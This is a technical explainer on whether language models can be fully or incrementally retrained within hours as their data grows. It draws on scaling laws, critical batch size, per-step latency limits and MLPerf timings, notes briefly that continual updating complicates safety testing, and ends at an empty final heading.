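# How fast AI models can be retrained on growing data, and what that means for safety

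## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model responds to what a user types, and a developer sets them by training the model on text. Training a large model takes weeks or months. After release, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so they contain no information about later events. But people keep producing new text, and if a model kept learning from it, its dataset would keep growing.

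The claim at issue is that a developer could retrain such a system in hours however large its dataset had grown. The words "however large" carry most of the weight, since plenty of small models retrain in hours already. The claim has no settled wording, and it can mean at least three different things:

1. Full retraining in hours. The developer discards the old weights, starts again from random ones and trains on all the data, old and new. Given enough hardware, this takes hours for any amount of data.
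2. An incremental update in hours. The developer takes the existing model and trains it further, mostly on the new data. The cost depends on how much new data there is, and the size of the old dataset drops out.
3. Learning with no long training run at all. The system takes in new information by some other route, for instance by storing it as text to look up later.

Different evidence would refute each of these. Full retraining in hours fails if part of the work has to happen in sequence and that part grows with the data. An incremental update could finish on time but be useless if the model lost earlier abilities (researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting). Learning without a training run is the easiest to make fast, but it may not teach a model as much as training does.

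### How a developer trains and releases a model

A toy model might have one million weights and a dataset of ten million tokens. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one. The weights start as random numbers. The developer feeds in 10,000 tokens, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the text runs "water boils at a hundred" and the next token is "degrees", the untrained model gives "degrees" almost no chance. The loss is a number that measures how poor the predictions were over all 10,000 tokens. The training software then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes all one million changes at once.

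Each training step processes 10,000 tokens, the batch size, and then updates the model's weights. Processors can work on the tokens in a batch in parallel because the same weights apply to all of them. The steps must run in sequence because each starts from the weights the previous one produced. One pass through the dataset takes 1,000 steps. If the developer saves a copy of the weights every 250 steps, the run produces four checkpoints, each a complete model that someone could test, release or return to.

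*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) documents the same procedure at full size. Apertus is a Swiss family of open models, and the larger model has 70 billion weights. Its developers trained that model on 15 trillion tokens in about 1.1 million steps, with a batch size of 8.4 million tokens at first and 16.8 million later. They saved a checkpoint every 250 steps because they expected some hardware to fail every few hours on a machine of that size. The checkpoints also let them reverse an experiment with a less precise number format. The format sped up training by about a quarter, but the loss shot up after about 300 billion tokens, so the team went back to the earlier weights and format.

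This long phase, called pretraining, yields a model that continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training follows, which for Apertus meant further training on example conversations and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. Much of a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing certain requests, comes from post-training, though the Apertus team had also filtered toxic text and personal data out of the pretraining set. Before releasing the weights, the team ran safety benchmarks and tried dangerous questions by hand, and found nothing it thought justified a delay.

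The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the development cycle in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, and deploy. A frozen model's weights do not change while people use it, even when users correct its mistakes. Improvements come in the next version, which goes through the same cycle.

It is harder to say how much retraining a new version involves. A developer can continue training an existing model on new data mixed with some old data, a practice known as replay. Or the developer can leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies the model's behaviour. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, overstates the work required when it says that developers who want to update a model have to retrain it on everything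 it has already learned plus the new material. The article itself goes on to describe ways around this.

A short update interval (the time from one released checkpoint to the next) is also poor evidence that anyone trains a flagship from scratch in that time, let alone in ten hours. In *Why Do AI Model Releases Keep Coming?*, published in Arabic by Asharq Al-Awsat, Sullivan (2026) counted the days between flagship releases in 2026. Anthropic's average fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 so far in the second, while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51. But many of these releases repackage an existing flagship in a cheaper or more specialised form, and the gap between wholly new flagships hardly changed.

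### How much computing full retraining takes

A short rule gives the computing that a training run needs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting operations. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per weight for every token, and so

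C ≈ 6ND

where C is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens that the run processes. D is also the batch size multiplied by the number of steps. The rule is still in everyday use: *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls it "the standard approximation". Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only part of their weights for any one token, and for these N counts only the active part.

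For a model of Apertus's size the sum is

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues put their actual run at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about 7 percent above the rule's estimate. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, including operations that grow with the length of text the model handles at once, but it is close enough here.

The computing required, C, rises in direct proportion to the amount of data, D. Doubling the data therefore doubles the training time on the same hardware at the same efficiency. Full retraining can stay within a fixed number of hours only if the developer keeps adding processors as the data grows.

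To finish in ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, the hardware would have to perform 1.75 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The number of processors needed depends on how fast each one runs. The H100, an Nvidia processor that many developers have used for training, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, but real runs fall well short of that. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports an average of 558 trillion across its own runs. For Llama 3, a much larger project at Meta, *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives 38 to 43 percent of peak. The Apertus run used about 6 million processor-hours on a related Nvidia chip, which provides a separate check on the number of processors needed.

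| Assumed speed | Operations per second per processor | Processors for a ten-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at peak | 989 trillion | about 177,000 |
| H100 as measured in *Deep Ignorance* | 558 trillion | about 314,000 |
| H100 at 40 percent of peak, as for Llama 3 | 396 trillion | about 442,000 |
| Apertus's own processor-hours | about 312 trillion | about 600,000 |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Even the peak-speed figure is about eleven times that. Someone who believes full retraining in hours is possible could reply that getting this much hardware is only a matter of money.

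The reply depends on the work dividing without loss, so that 300,000 processors do exactly 300,000 times as much as one. Apertus shows why that is a large assumption. Its developers estimate that a smooth run would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors, which allows about seven seconds for each of the 1.1 million steps. Finishing the same steps in ten hours would allow 33 milliseconds for each. The developer could instead take fewer steps with bigger batches, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, adding data to each step saves few further steps. The question for the theory is whether the work can divide without loss. The compute rule cannot answer it, because it gives the same C for a million small steps as for a thousand huge ones.

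By the same rule, an incremental update takes little compute. Training the 70-billion-weight model on one billion new tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which about 21 H100s could perform in ten hours at the speed that *Deep Ignorance* reports. This calculation excludes the 15 trillion old tokens. If the developer mixes in one old token for every new one as replay, the update needs about 42 H100s, which is still very few. The open question is what the model retains after the update, since compute is clearly not the obstacle.

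### Kinds of updating that share similar names

*Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a guide from the cloud data company Snowflake, uses "continuous training" to mean automated retraining on a schedule or in response to a trigger, such as a drop in accuracy. In the guide's example, the system is idle for a week, starts a job on Monday night and produces a candidate model several hours later. The candidate must pass an evaluation before it replaces the old model. The training is therefore not continuous, and it produces separate versions, each with a record of the data used to train it.

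Online learning has no separate runs. The model adjusts its weights a little as each new observation arrives.

Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, adopt a common definition of continual learning, in which a model learns from a continuous stream of data and adapts to it while preserving what it learned before. Online learning does not in itself require this preservation, and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, treats the two as competing approaches. His data come from Bosch, where models that predict machine maintenance had to cope with 25 product configurations over five years. Continual learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with a set of alternatives that included online learning. The Bosch machines also generate so much sensor data that keeping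 all of it is often infeasible, and however fast retraining becomes, it can't use data that has been discarded.

The term "continual learning" is used in different ways. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses it for a model whose weights change during deployment, in response to its users. The broader definition also covers training an existing model on each month's new text and releasing the result as a frozen checkpoint, provided the model retains its earlier abilities. The distinction matters because testers can examine a monthly checkpoint before anyone uses it, but they can't do the same for changes that happen while a model is in use.

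Memory kept as text does not change the model's weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes several forms. Chatbots summarise past conversations into a user profile and insert it at the start of the next one. Coding agents load a file of instructions at the beginning of every session. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the software compresses hours of activity into a few thousand tokens. Changes to this kind of memory take effect at once and are easy to reverse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

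### Why speed matters for safety

Developers apply safeguards to a particular checkpoint, and testers examine a particular checkpoint. When a government institute tests a model for dangerous capabilities, its report describes the model the public will use only because the weights stay the same between testing and use. In IBM's article *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart of IBM says of reliability in general, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi warning that once models keep learning after deployment, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid.

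What a developer has to redo depends on the kind of update. Full retraining discards the earlier post-training, so the developer must repeat the safety training and then the tests. An incremental update starts from weights that have already passed the safety tests, but the model's refusals and general abilities depend on the same weights, so training meant to change one can disturb the other. Text memory doesn't change the tested weights, but the text a model reads can still change its behavior.

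Testing also takes time. If a thorough round of tests takes two weeks and the developer releases a new checkpoint every ten hours, 33 more checkpoints will be out by the time the testers finish with one.

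## Theory: why training time grows with data even on unlimited hardware

Training steps run one after another, so a run can never finish sooner than

minimum training time = number of steps × shortest possible time per step.

Extra processors can shorten each training step, but only down to some minimum time, and they can let each step process more data. Full retraining can therefore take only hours for any amount of data only if the number of steps eventually stops growing as the data grows.

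A developer with unlimited hardware could keep training fast at any dataset size by putting all the data into one batch and taking a single step, but the model would be barely better than the random weights it started from. The claim therefore needs the condition that the new model should be about as good as the data allows. The question is then how the number of steps needed to reach a given loss depends on the amount of data.

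### Buying fewer steps with more data

At each step, the training software estimates which way to move the weights, called the gradient, from the tokens in the batch. A small batch gives a noisy estimate because so few passages don't represent the whole dataset well. Doubling a small batch reduces the noise enough to support a step about twice as large, so one larger step replaces two small ones while using the same amount of data. But once the estimate is accurate, adding data to the batch hardly changes the direction. Training still takes many steps because each gradient is accurate only near the current weights.

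In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI put this into a formula for the progress that one step makes, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, restate:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The noise scale is a batch size that depends on how noisy the gradients are. A batch of that size achieves half the maximum progress per step. A batch ten times as large achieves 91 percent of the maximum, and one a hundred times as large achieves 99 percent.

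For a whole run, McCandlish and colleagues proposed a matching trade-off between steps and data. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, writes it as

(K/Kmin − 1)(D/Dmin − 1) = 1

Here K is the number of steps and D is the number of tokens a run uses to reach a given loss. Kmin is the fewest steps that could reach that loss with unlimited data in each step, and Dmin is the fewest tokens that could reach it with unlimited steps. The critical batch size is Dmin divided by Kmin.

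A run that takes 10 percent more steps than the minimum has K/Kmin − 1 = 0.1, so D/Dmin − 1 = 10, and it must process 11 times the minimum data. Getting within 1 percent requires 101 times the minimum data.

| Batch size, relative to the critical batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 11 |
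| 100 times | 1.01 | 101 |

With unlimited hardware, a developer could process 11 times as many tokens, but would probably not have 11 times as much text and would have to train on the same text repeatedly, which causes other problems. No amount of data can bring the run below Kmin.

Kmin is specific to a given loss. Developers train on more data to reach a lower loss, which takes more steps. The number of steps therefore grows with the size of the dataset, even though D and K look like substitutes in the formula.

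A known fault of the formula is that it implies a batch size of one uses data most efficiently. Schaipp points out that this conflicts with results for AdamW, a widely used optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights). With AdamW, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data is well above one and grows with the amount of data.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a related failure in runs that hold the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, constant for most of training. Many recent models use a schedule of this kind, called warmup-stable-decay. At high losses, smaller batches needed less data to reach a given loss, as the formula requires. At lower losses, larger batches needed less.

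The replacement formula from Zhou and colleagues has three pieces. Near the minimum number of steps, the data requirement rises sharply. With more steps it falls to a lowest point, which marks the most data-efficient batch size, and then rises in a straight line. They fitted the formula to five models of 122 million to 1 billion weights, with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, and the fit was good. The correction changes little for the retraining claim, since the formula still has a minimum number of steps. It is not independent proof that such a minimum exists, though, because they built the minimum into the equation before fitting it.

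### Critical batch size follows the data

If the critical batch size grew as fast as the dataset, the number of training steps would stay constant, and unlimited hardware could keep training time constant too. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured how fast the critical batch size grows.

To define the critical batch size in a way that experiments could apply, Zhang and colleagues compare training runs with an ideal in which each doubling of the batch size, starting from the best one for a given model and dataset, halves the number of steps. In practice, the savings fall short of this ideal as the batch grows. They define the critical batch size as the largest at which a run needs at most 20 percent more steps than the ideal. The 20 percent threshold is a convention, and they say another figure would also work.

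Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 85 million to 1.2 billion weights, on a public collection of web text. They trained each size with a reference batch of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, on about 20 tokens per weight, and took the resulting loss as the target. Then they counted the steps that other batch sizes needed to reach it. Ordinary learning-rate schedules require the developer to fix the end of the run in advance, so they kept the learning rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights. This let each run continue until it reached the target.

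When they enlarged the model and the data together, the critical batch size grew. To find out which was responsible, they held one fixed at a time. With a 302-million-weight model, the critical batch size grew as D^0.47, where D is the amount of data, so ten times the data roughly tripled it. With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, the exponent for model size was only 0.087, so a model ten times as large raised the critical batch size by about a fifth. The results were similar when they made the model deeper instead of wider, and when they used longer text sequences.

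This makes it harder to fully retrain a model in hours, because a larger batch offsets only part of the growth in data. With ten times the data and about three times the batch size, the run needs about 3.4 times as many steps.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a version of the result for linear regression, a far simpler learning problem than language modelling. The method is the same in outline: small batches, one update after another, with the average of all the weights as the output. In their setting the smallest number of steps that keeps the error falling at the best possible rate grows as

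D^(p / min(q, 2p + 1))

where p describes how quickly the variation in the inputs falls off from the most variable direction to the least, and q how quickly the useful signal falls off. The theorem requires p to be greater than 1 and q to be greater than p. With p = 2 and q = 4 the exponent is one half, so a hundred times the data takes ten times the steps. For all permitted values the exponent lies between one third and 1, so the steps always grow.

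The theorem covers a particular method, however, and a different method might not be subject to it. Linear regression is itself an example. The exact best fit depends on the data only through a few sums, which processors can compute in parallel. After that, there is one system of equations to solve, and its size doesn't depend on the number of data points. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for large language models, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

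### From batch size to number of steps

Schaipp's paper offers a formula that handles steps and batch size together and avoids the conflict with AdamW. He calls it the three-term law:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

N is the number of weights, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps. The other letters are constants that he fits to real training runs (C here is not the amount of computing). Each fraction measures the error from one limitation: a model that is too small, batches that are too small or too few steps.

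Suppose a developer doing full retraining fixes K to meet a ten-hour deadline and puts all additional data into bigger batches. The formula's B/M^β term shrinks towards zero, but its C/K^γ term stays the same. Past some point, more data barely lowers the loss, no matter how many processors are available.

For a fixed dataset, where D = M × K, the batch size that minimises the loss grows as D^(γ/(β+γ)), so the number of steps grows as D^(β/(β+γ)). Schaipp fitted the law to 246 data points from runs that Li and colleagues had published, and got a batch exponent of 0.566. Li and colleagues had fitted their own rule, Step-Law, directly to the best batch sizes and got 0.571. Schaipp also lists earlier results from Bergsma and colleagues and from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The table converts each batch exponent into growth in steps and adds the critical batch size from Zhang and colleagues.

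| Source of the batch rule | Batch grows as | Steps grow as | Steps for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues | D^0.383 | D^0.617 | 4.1 times |
| Zhang and colleagues (critical batch size) | D^0.47 | D^0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Schaipp's three-term law | D^0.566 | D^0.434 | 2.7 times |
| Li and colleagues (Step-Law) | D^0.571 | D^0.429 | 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek | D^0.688 | D^0.312 | 2.1 times |

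The sources differ widely on how fast the batch size grows with data, but none reports it growing as fast as the data, which full retraining in a fixed time would require.

Step-Law gives the batch size in tokens as M = 0.58 × D^0.571, where D is the number of training tokens. For 15 trillion tokens, the size of the Apertus run, the formula gives a batch of about 19 million tokens, close to the 16.8 million that Apertus used later in training. The run then takes about 775,000 steps, or nine days at one second per step. With 150 trillion tokens, the run needs about 2.7 times as many steps and lasts 24 days.

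The nine-day figure is illustrative, for two reasons. First, the calculation extends Step-Law well beyond the runs that Li and colleagues fitted it to. Second, it uses the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a given dataset, and a larger batch could finish sooner. Schaipp estimates that batch sizes within a range of about fourfold waste no more than 5 percent of the computing, so a developer in a hurry could roughly double the batch size and halve the number of steps while wasting little computing.

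It is unclear how much further the developer could cut the number of steps. Under the three-term law, the minimum number of steps needed to reach the same loss, with unlimited data in each step, is a constant fraction of the number at the best batch size. Taken literally, Schaipp's fitted exponents put that fraction at about 1 percent, whereas under the older formula a run at the critical batch size could cut its steps only by half. The 1 percent figure is doubtful, because Schaipp found that the law predicts the best batch size well but predicts the loss poorly at other batch sizes. His fit also puts E at about zero, which would mean that a perfect model could predict every next word with certainty. The growth rate is more reliable, because as long as the fraction is constant, whatever its value, the minimum number of steps grows with the data exactly as fast as the number at the best batch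 size.

### The shortest possible step

The other half of the calculation is the time per step. A language model processes text through a series of blocks, each of which needs the output of the one before. Every step runs through the blocks forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out the changes to the weights. Splitting a block across more processors makes the arithmetic faster, but each operation also has a fixed delay that splitting doesn't remove. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive a lower limit from this:

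training time ≥ 4 × L × t_L × (D/b)

- L is the number of blocks. Their simplified model has two matrix multiplications per block in each direction, which is where the 4 comes from.
- t_L is the shortest time for one matrix multiplication, including communication between processors.
- D is the number of tokens in the run and b is the number of tokens in a batch, so D/b is the number of steps.

They measured a minimum time of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, an older Nvidia processor. They set t_L at 9 microseconds because messages between processors also take microseconds. With 100 blocks, each step must take at least 3.6 milliseconds.

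They ask how large a training run could be if it had to finish within three months. Their baseline uses a batch of 4 million tokens and the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight. Beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, processors spend so much time moving data that efficiency drops. A developer can still go faster by adding processors, but each one adds less speed. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, delays alone take up the three months, and adding processors no longer helps. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plainer account of the same work from the research institute where Erdil was based, calls this the "latency wall" and puts it at a model of 400 trillion weights.

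Three months is a generous deadline compared with ten hours, which leaves time for 10 million steps at 3.6 milliseconds each. With 4 million tokens per step, and on the paper's baseline assumptions, no amount of hardware could train a 100-block model on more than 40 trillion tokens in ten hours, which is less than three times the size of the Apertus dataset.

The efficiency limit is lower still. In the paper's simplified formulas, both limits scale with the square of the time allowed, so cutting the time from three months to ten hours lowers the efficiency limit to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the Apertus run. Both limits also scale with the square of the batch size, and the batch size Apertus used later in training would raise the efficiency limit to roughly the size of that run. A ten-hour Apertus run would therefore be at the edge of what processors can do efficiently.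 The processor counts given earlier for such a run may well be too low, because they assume that the work divides without loss.

Both limits depend heavily on how large batches can become. The baseline assumes that batch size grows slowly with total compute. If it grows as fast as the data from Zhang and colleagues suggest, Epoch AI finds that efficiency starts to drop at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the drop at about 3 × 10³³ FLOP with DeepSeek's still faster growth, which they consider rather optimistic. In their most optimistic scenario, the wall moves to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year. Better hardware helps less. They doubt that delays can fall by much more than a factor of ten without a major change in technology, and a tenfold reduction would allow at most a hundred times more compute.

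Developers also can't expect to get near the floor of 3.6 milliseconds in practice. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, simulated training steps for a 70-billion-weight model on H100s, with a batch of about 4 million tokens. A conventional arrangement on 4,096 processors took about 2.1 seconds a step. An arrangement designed purely for speed took about 0.56 seconds on 32,768 processors, and splitting the model further didn't make it faster. These times are projections from a fitted model of the hardware, not timings of real runs. Combining them with the Step-Law figures, and assuming that larger batches take no longer, gives the following durations.

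| Time per step | 15 trillion tokens (775,000 steps) | 150 trillion tokens (2.1 million steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9 days | 24 days |
| 0.56 seconds (Min's fastest simulated arrangement) | 5 days | 13 days |
| 46 milliseconds | 10 hours | 27 hours |
| 3.6 milliseconds (theoretical floor) | 46 minutes | 2 hours |

The theory therefore does not rule out full retraining in hours on datasets of the present size. If each step took the theoretical minimum time, a 15-trillion-token run would take less than an hour, though it would need at least 5.7 million H100s even if they sustained 40 percent of their peak speed. With Step-Law batches and that minimum step time, training would reach the ten-hour limit at about 6 quadrillion tokens, almost 400 times the Apertus dataset. At 0.56 seconds a step, it would reach the limit at only about 45 billion tokens. Neither step time allows retraining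 within ten hours on a dataset "however large", but the maximum size depends almost entirely on how close real steps can get to the theoretical minimum, and timed runs are better evidence of that than theory.

### Going over the same data many times

Everything so far assumes that the model sees each token once. Developers may not be able to keep training this way, because the supply of good human writing grows slowly while computing power grows fast. Min's paper studies what happens when the data runs out before the computing power does and the developer trains on the same data repeatedly.

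Min trained models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion weights on a fixed pool of 1 billion tokens, and tuned the other settings separately for each batch size. For all three models, a batch of about 64 sequences, or 262,000 tokens, gave the lowest loss on text that the model had not trained on, and both larger and smaller batches did worse. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered this loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Two published rules for single-pass training give batches about three and five times as large as the best one.

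The likely explanation is overfitting, where a model learns the particular text it was trained on and becomes worse at predicting other text. In the later passes, batches of 512 sequences gave a lower loss than batches of 64 on the training text but a higher loss on new text. The noise in small batches seems to limit overfitting. The run with batches of 16 overfitted anyway because it took so many steps.

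Small batches and repeated passes over the data both increase the number of training steps. Min extrapolated to a 70-billion-weight model with 10 trillion unique tokens. Getting nearly all the benefit from the data would take 214 passes in batches of 1,536 sequences, or about 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds a step on 6,144 H100s, the run would take 22.6 years. The fast arrangement would cut that to about six years. Even at 3.6 milliseconds a step, the run would take two weeks.

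The extrapolation is very large, from a model with 1.5 billion weights to one with 70 billion, and from at most 3 billion unique tokens to 10 trillion. Min calls the result illustrative, and the fit for batch size is fairly loose. The direction still matters for the retraining claim, because Min's fitted formulas imply that the number of training steps grows slightly faster than the data. The number of passes grows as the unique data to the power 0.51 and the batch size as the power 0.36, so the number of steps grows as the power 1.15. Ten times the unique data would need about 14 times the steps, compared with 2 to 4 times in single-pass training.

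A developer with a deadline would not attempt the 22-year run, and Min also found that the best setup depends on how much time is available. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, with time for only 8,000 steps, a large batch on 64 processors gave the best loss because it processed more data. With time for 32,000 steps, a small batch on 16 processors beat larger batches on more processors. Past a certain point, neither more processors nor more time improved the result.

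These findings limit how much a developer can learn from a dataset in a given time. They weaken the case for using spare hardware to cut the number of steps towards Kmin. Doing so takes many times the minimum number of tokens, so on a limited dataset the developer would have to combine large batches with repeated text, which led to overfitting in Min's experiments. A quick run on repeated data could still produce a useful model, and a developer who retrains often might accept a somewhat higher loss.

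### Possible ways around the limit

Better optimizers might slow the growth in training time. The batch rules above come mostly from AdamW, and Schaipp notes evidence that a newer optimizer called Muon works with larger batches. He leaves to future work whether Muon changes how fast batches can grow with the dataset or only allows a larger batch at every dataset size. If batches were always three times as large, training time would fall to a third but would still increase by the same proportion as the dataset grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also consider second-order methods, which use information about how the gradient changes as the model's parameters change. These might greatly raise critical batch sizes if they became practical, but computing the full information is normally infeasible, and approximations can make training unstable.

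Another proposal is to enlarge the batch during the run. The gradient's noise matters more as the loss falls, so larger batches are useful late in training even where they would waste data at the start. Zhou and colleagues compared a constant batch of 4 million tokens with one that grew from 2 to 4, 5 and then 6 million, moving to the next size after every 125 billion tokens. The growing batch gave a consistently lower training loss but didn't save steps. If each stage lasts 125 billion tokens, the schedule takes about 140,000 steps, against 125,000 for the constant batch. A more aggressive schedule might save steps, but this experiment is only evidence that growing the batch improves the model.

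Min tried several ways to get the benefits of small batches while keeping the speed of large ones. Reducing the batch size during the run did not help, and neither did training copies of the model separately and merging them once. Adding artificial noise made training unstable. The most promising method was DiLoCo, in which groups of processors each take a number of steps on their own (here 32) before combining their results. It raised accuracy on a common-sense test by about 2 to 3 points over the better of two ordinary runs with the same number of steps. It did not consistently lower the loss on new text, and Min regards it as unproven.

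Shallower models would shorten each step, since fewer blocks have to run in sequence. Epoch AI thinks that holding depth roughly constant as models grow could move the latency wall by many orders of magnitude, but finds very little research on how much this would reduce model quality. It considers larger batches the more plausible route.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) offers the most radical reply, that pretraining may be limited by the number of training steps rather than by data. The argument starts from softmax, the function that turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident in its predictions, softmax makes the gradients shrink in a regular way. The part of the loss that comes from incomplete training then falls as training time (the learning rate summed over all steps) to the power −1/3, whatever the data looks like. Halving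 that part of the loss therefore takes eight times as much training time.

On this view, more data lowers the loss because, in single-pass training, it also means more steps. Liu and Gore show that their law fits published results for three families of models, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer. Independent estimates of how loss falls with data in the Chinchilla runs gave exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of one third. Liu and Gore suggest that once a dataset is large and varied enough, further progress may come from more steps, possibly on the same data.

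If Liu and Gore are right, retraining time need not grow with the dataset. A developer could keep the number of steps fixed, draw the batches from a growing collection and reach about the same loss each time. That would support a weak form of the claim, in which the time stays constant but the model improves little beyond knowing about newer things. It would also mean training on a sample of the data instead of all of it, which is a different proposal. It would not shorten the run, because extra hardware cannot run the steps in parallel. Liu and Gore do allow the learning rate to rise with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves the number of steps but uses twice as many tokens.

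Liu and Gore's paper is a position paper, and they say the hypothesis needs more verification. Min's experiments count against the suggestion that reusing data can keep improving a model. Even with training settings that Min had adjusted for repetition, the 1.5-billion-weight model reached its best loss after 32 passes over the same text, and further steps did not improve it.

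## Timed training runs: what takes minutes, hours and months

MLPerf Training is an industry contest for training speed. MLCommons, the consortium that runs it, sets a model and a target quality, and entrants report how long their machines took to reach that quality. The largest model in the November 2026 round, version 6.1, is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. According to IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report on the round, Nvidia's fastest entry finished in 1.38 minutes on 10,240 processors. At that pace, ten hours looks like more than enough time to train any model in use today.

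However, the 83 seconds cover what MLCommons (2026) calls "only a small slice" of full training. Entrants start from weights that DeepSeek had already trained and stop once the loss on a set of test passages reaches 3.6. Early in training, a mixture-of-experts model sends too many tokens to some of its parts and too few to others. That phase would have filled about half of the test, so the organisers skipped it.

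### How small the slice is

The MLPerf test for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, times how long the model takes to adjust to an unfamiliar tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The clock stops when the model's loss has fallen far enough. MLCommons first trained a starting checkpoint on 32 billion tokens, but runs that continued from it varied too much to compare. It then switched to Meta's finished model, which had nothing left to learn from C4, the public collection of web text that the test uses. MLCommons therefore replaced the tokenizer to give the model something to learn.

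NVIDIA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much training this test involves. In June 2025, the company reported that 512 of its Blackwell processors took 121 minutes, running at up to 1,960 trillion operations per second each. That comes to at most 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 3 billion tokens by the compute rule. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, 5,000 times as many. A year later, NVIDIA listed a record of 7.07 minutes for the same test, using 8,192 processors. At that speed, 5,000 times as much training would take about 25 days.

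The table gives the fastest times for several tests, except in the last row, which gives Google's own entry. The DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen times come from the November round and the others from the June round.

| Model and type of training | Starting weights | Stopping rule | Processors | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights, pretraining | Already trained | Loss of 3.6 | 10,240 | 1.38 |
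| Llama 3.1, 405 billion, pretraining | Already trained, new tokenizer | Fixed loss | 8,192 | 7.07 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion, pretraining | Random | Fixed quality | 512 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, pretraining | Random | Loss of 3.3 | 1,024 | 4.46 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, adapter only | Already trained | Fixed quality | 512 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion, reinforcement learning | Already trained | 69 percent on coding tasks | 640 | 18.02 |

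Two of the pretraining tests start from random weights, but they also stop early. The 8-billion-weight test uses only part of C4, and MLCommons chose that model because it is small enough to run on a single server. MLCommons (2026) describes the test for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, as a "representative sliver" of end-to-end training. The adapter result is more directly useful to a developer because it shows that a small update to a 70-billion-weight model can take 24 seconds.

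MLPerf is better evidence on how well the work divides among processors. In Google's DeepSeek-V3 entries, going from 2,048 to 4,096 chips nearly halved the time, from 5.03 to 2.62 minutes. The next doubling cut it only to 1.70 minutes, which is about 77 percent as fast as perfect scaling would be. Nvidia's results follow the same pattern. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports about 97 percent efficiency in going from 256 to 1,024 of the company's newest processors. On the previous generation, increasing the cluster tenfold from 1,024 processors made training only 5.8 times as fast.

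These results are good partly because the rules require large training steps. Each step on DeepSeek-V3 must process at least 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens, so there is a lot of work to share out within a step. The organisers set that minimum because it was the peak batch size in DeepSeek's own training.

Much larger clusters already exist. Hardwareluxx's German report *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 550,000 Nvidia processors, 67 times the number used for the Llama record. If the work could be divided without loss, the 25-day run would take about nine hours, so at least one company has roughly the hardware needed for full retraining in hours. But efficiency losses in the MLPerf results begin at a few thousand processors, and no entry uses close to half a million.

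### Complete runs on small models

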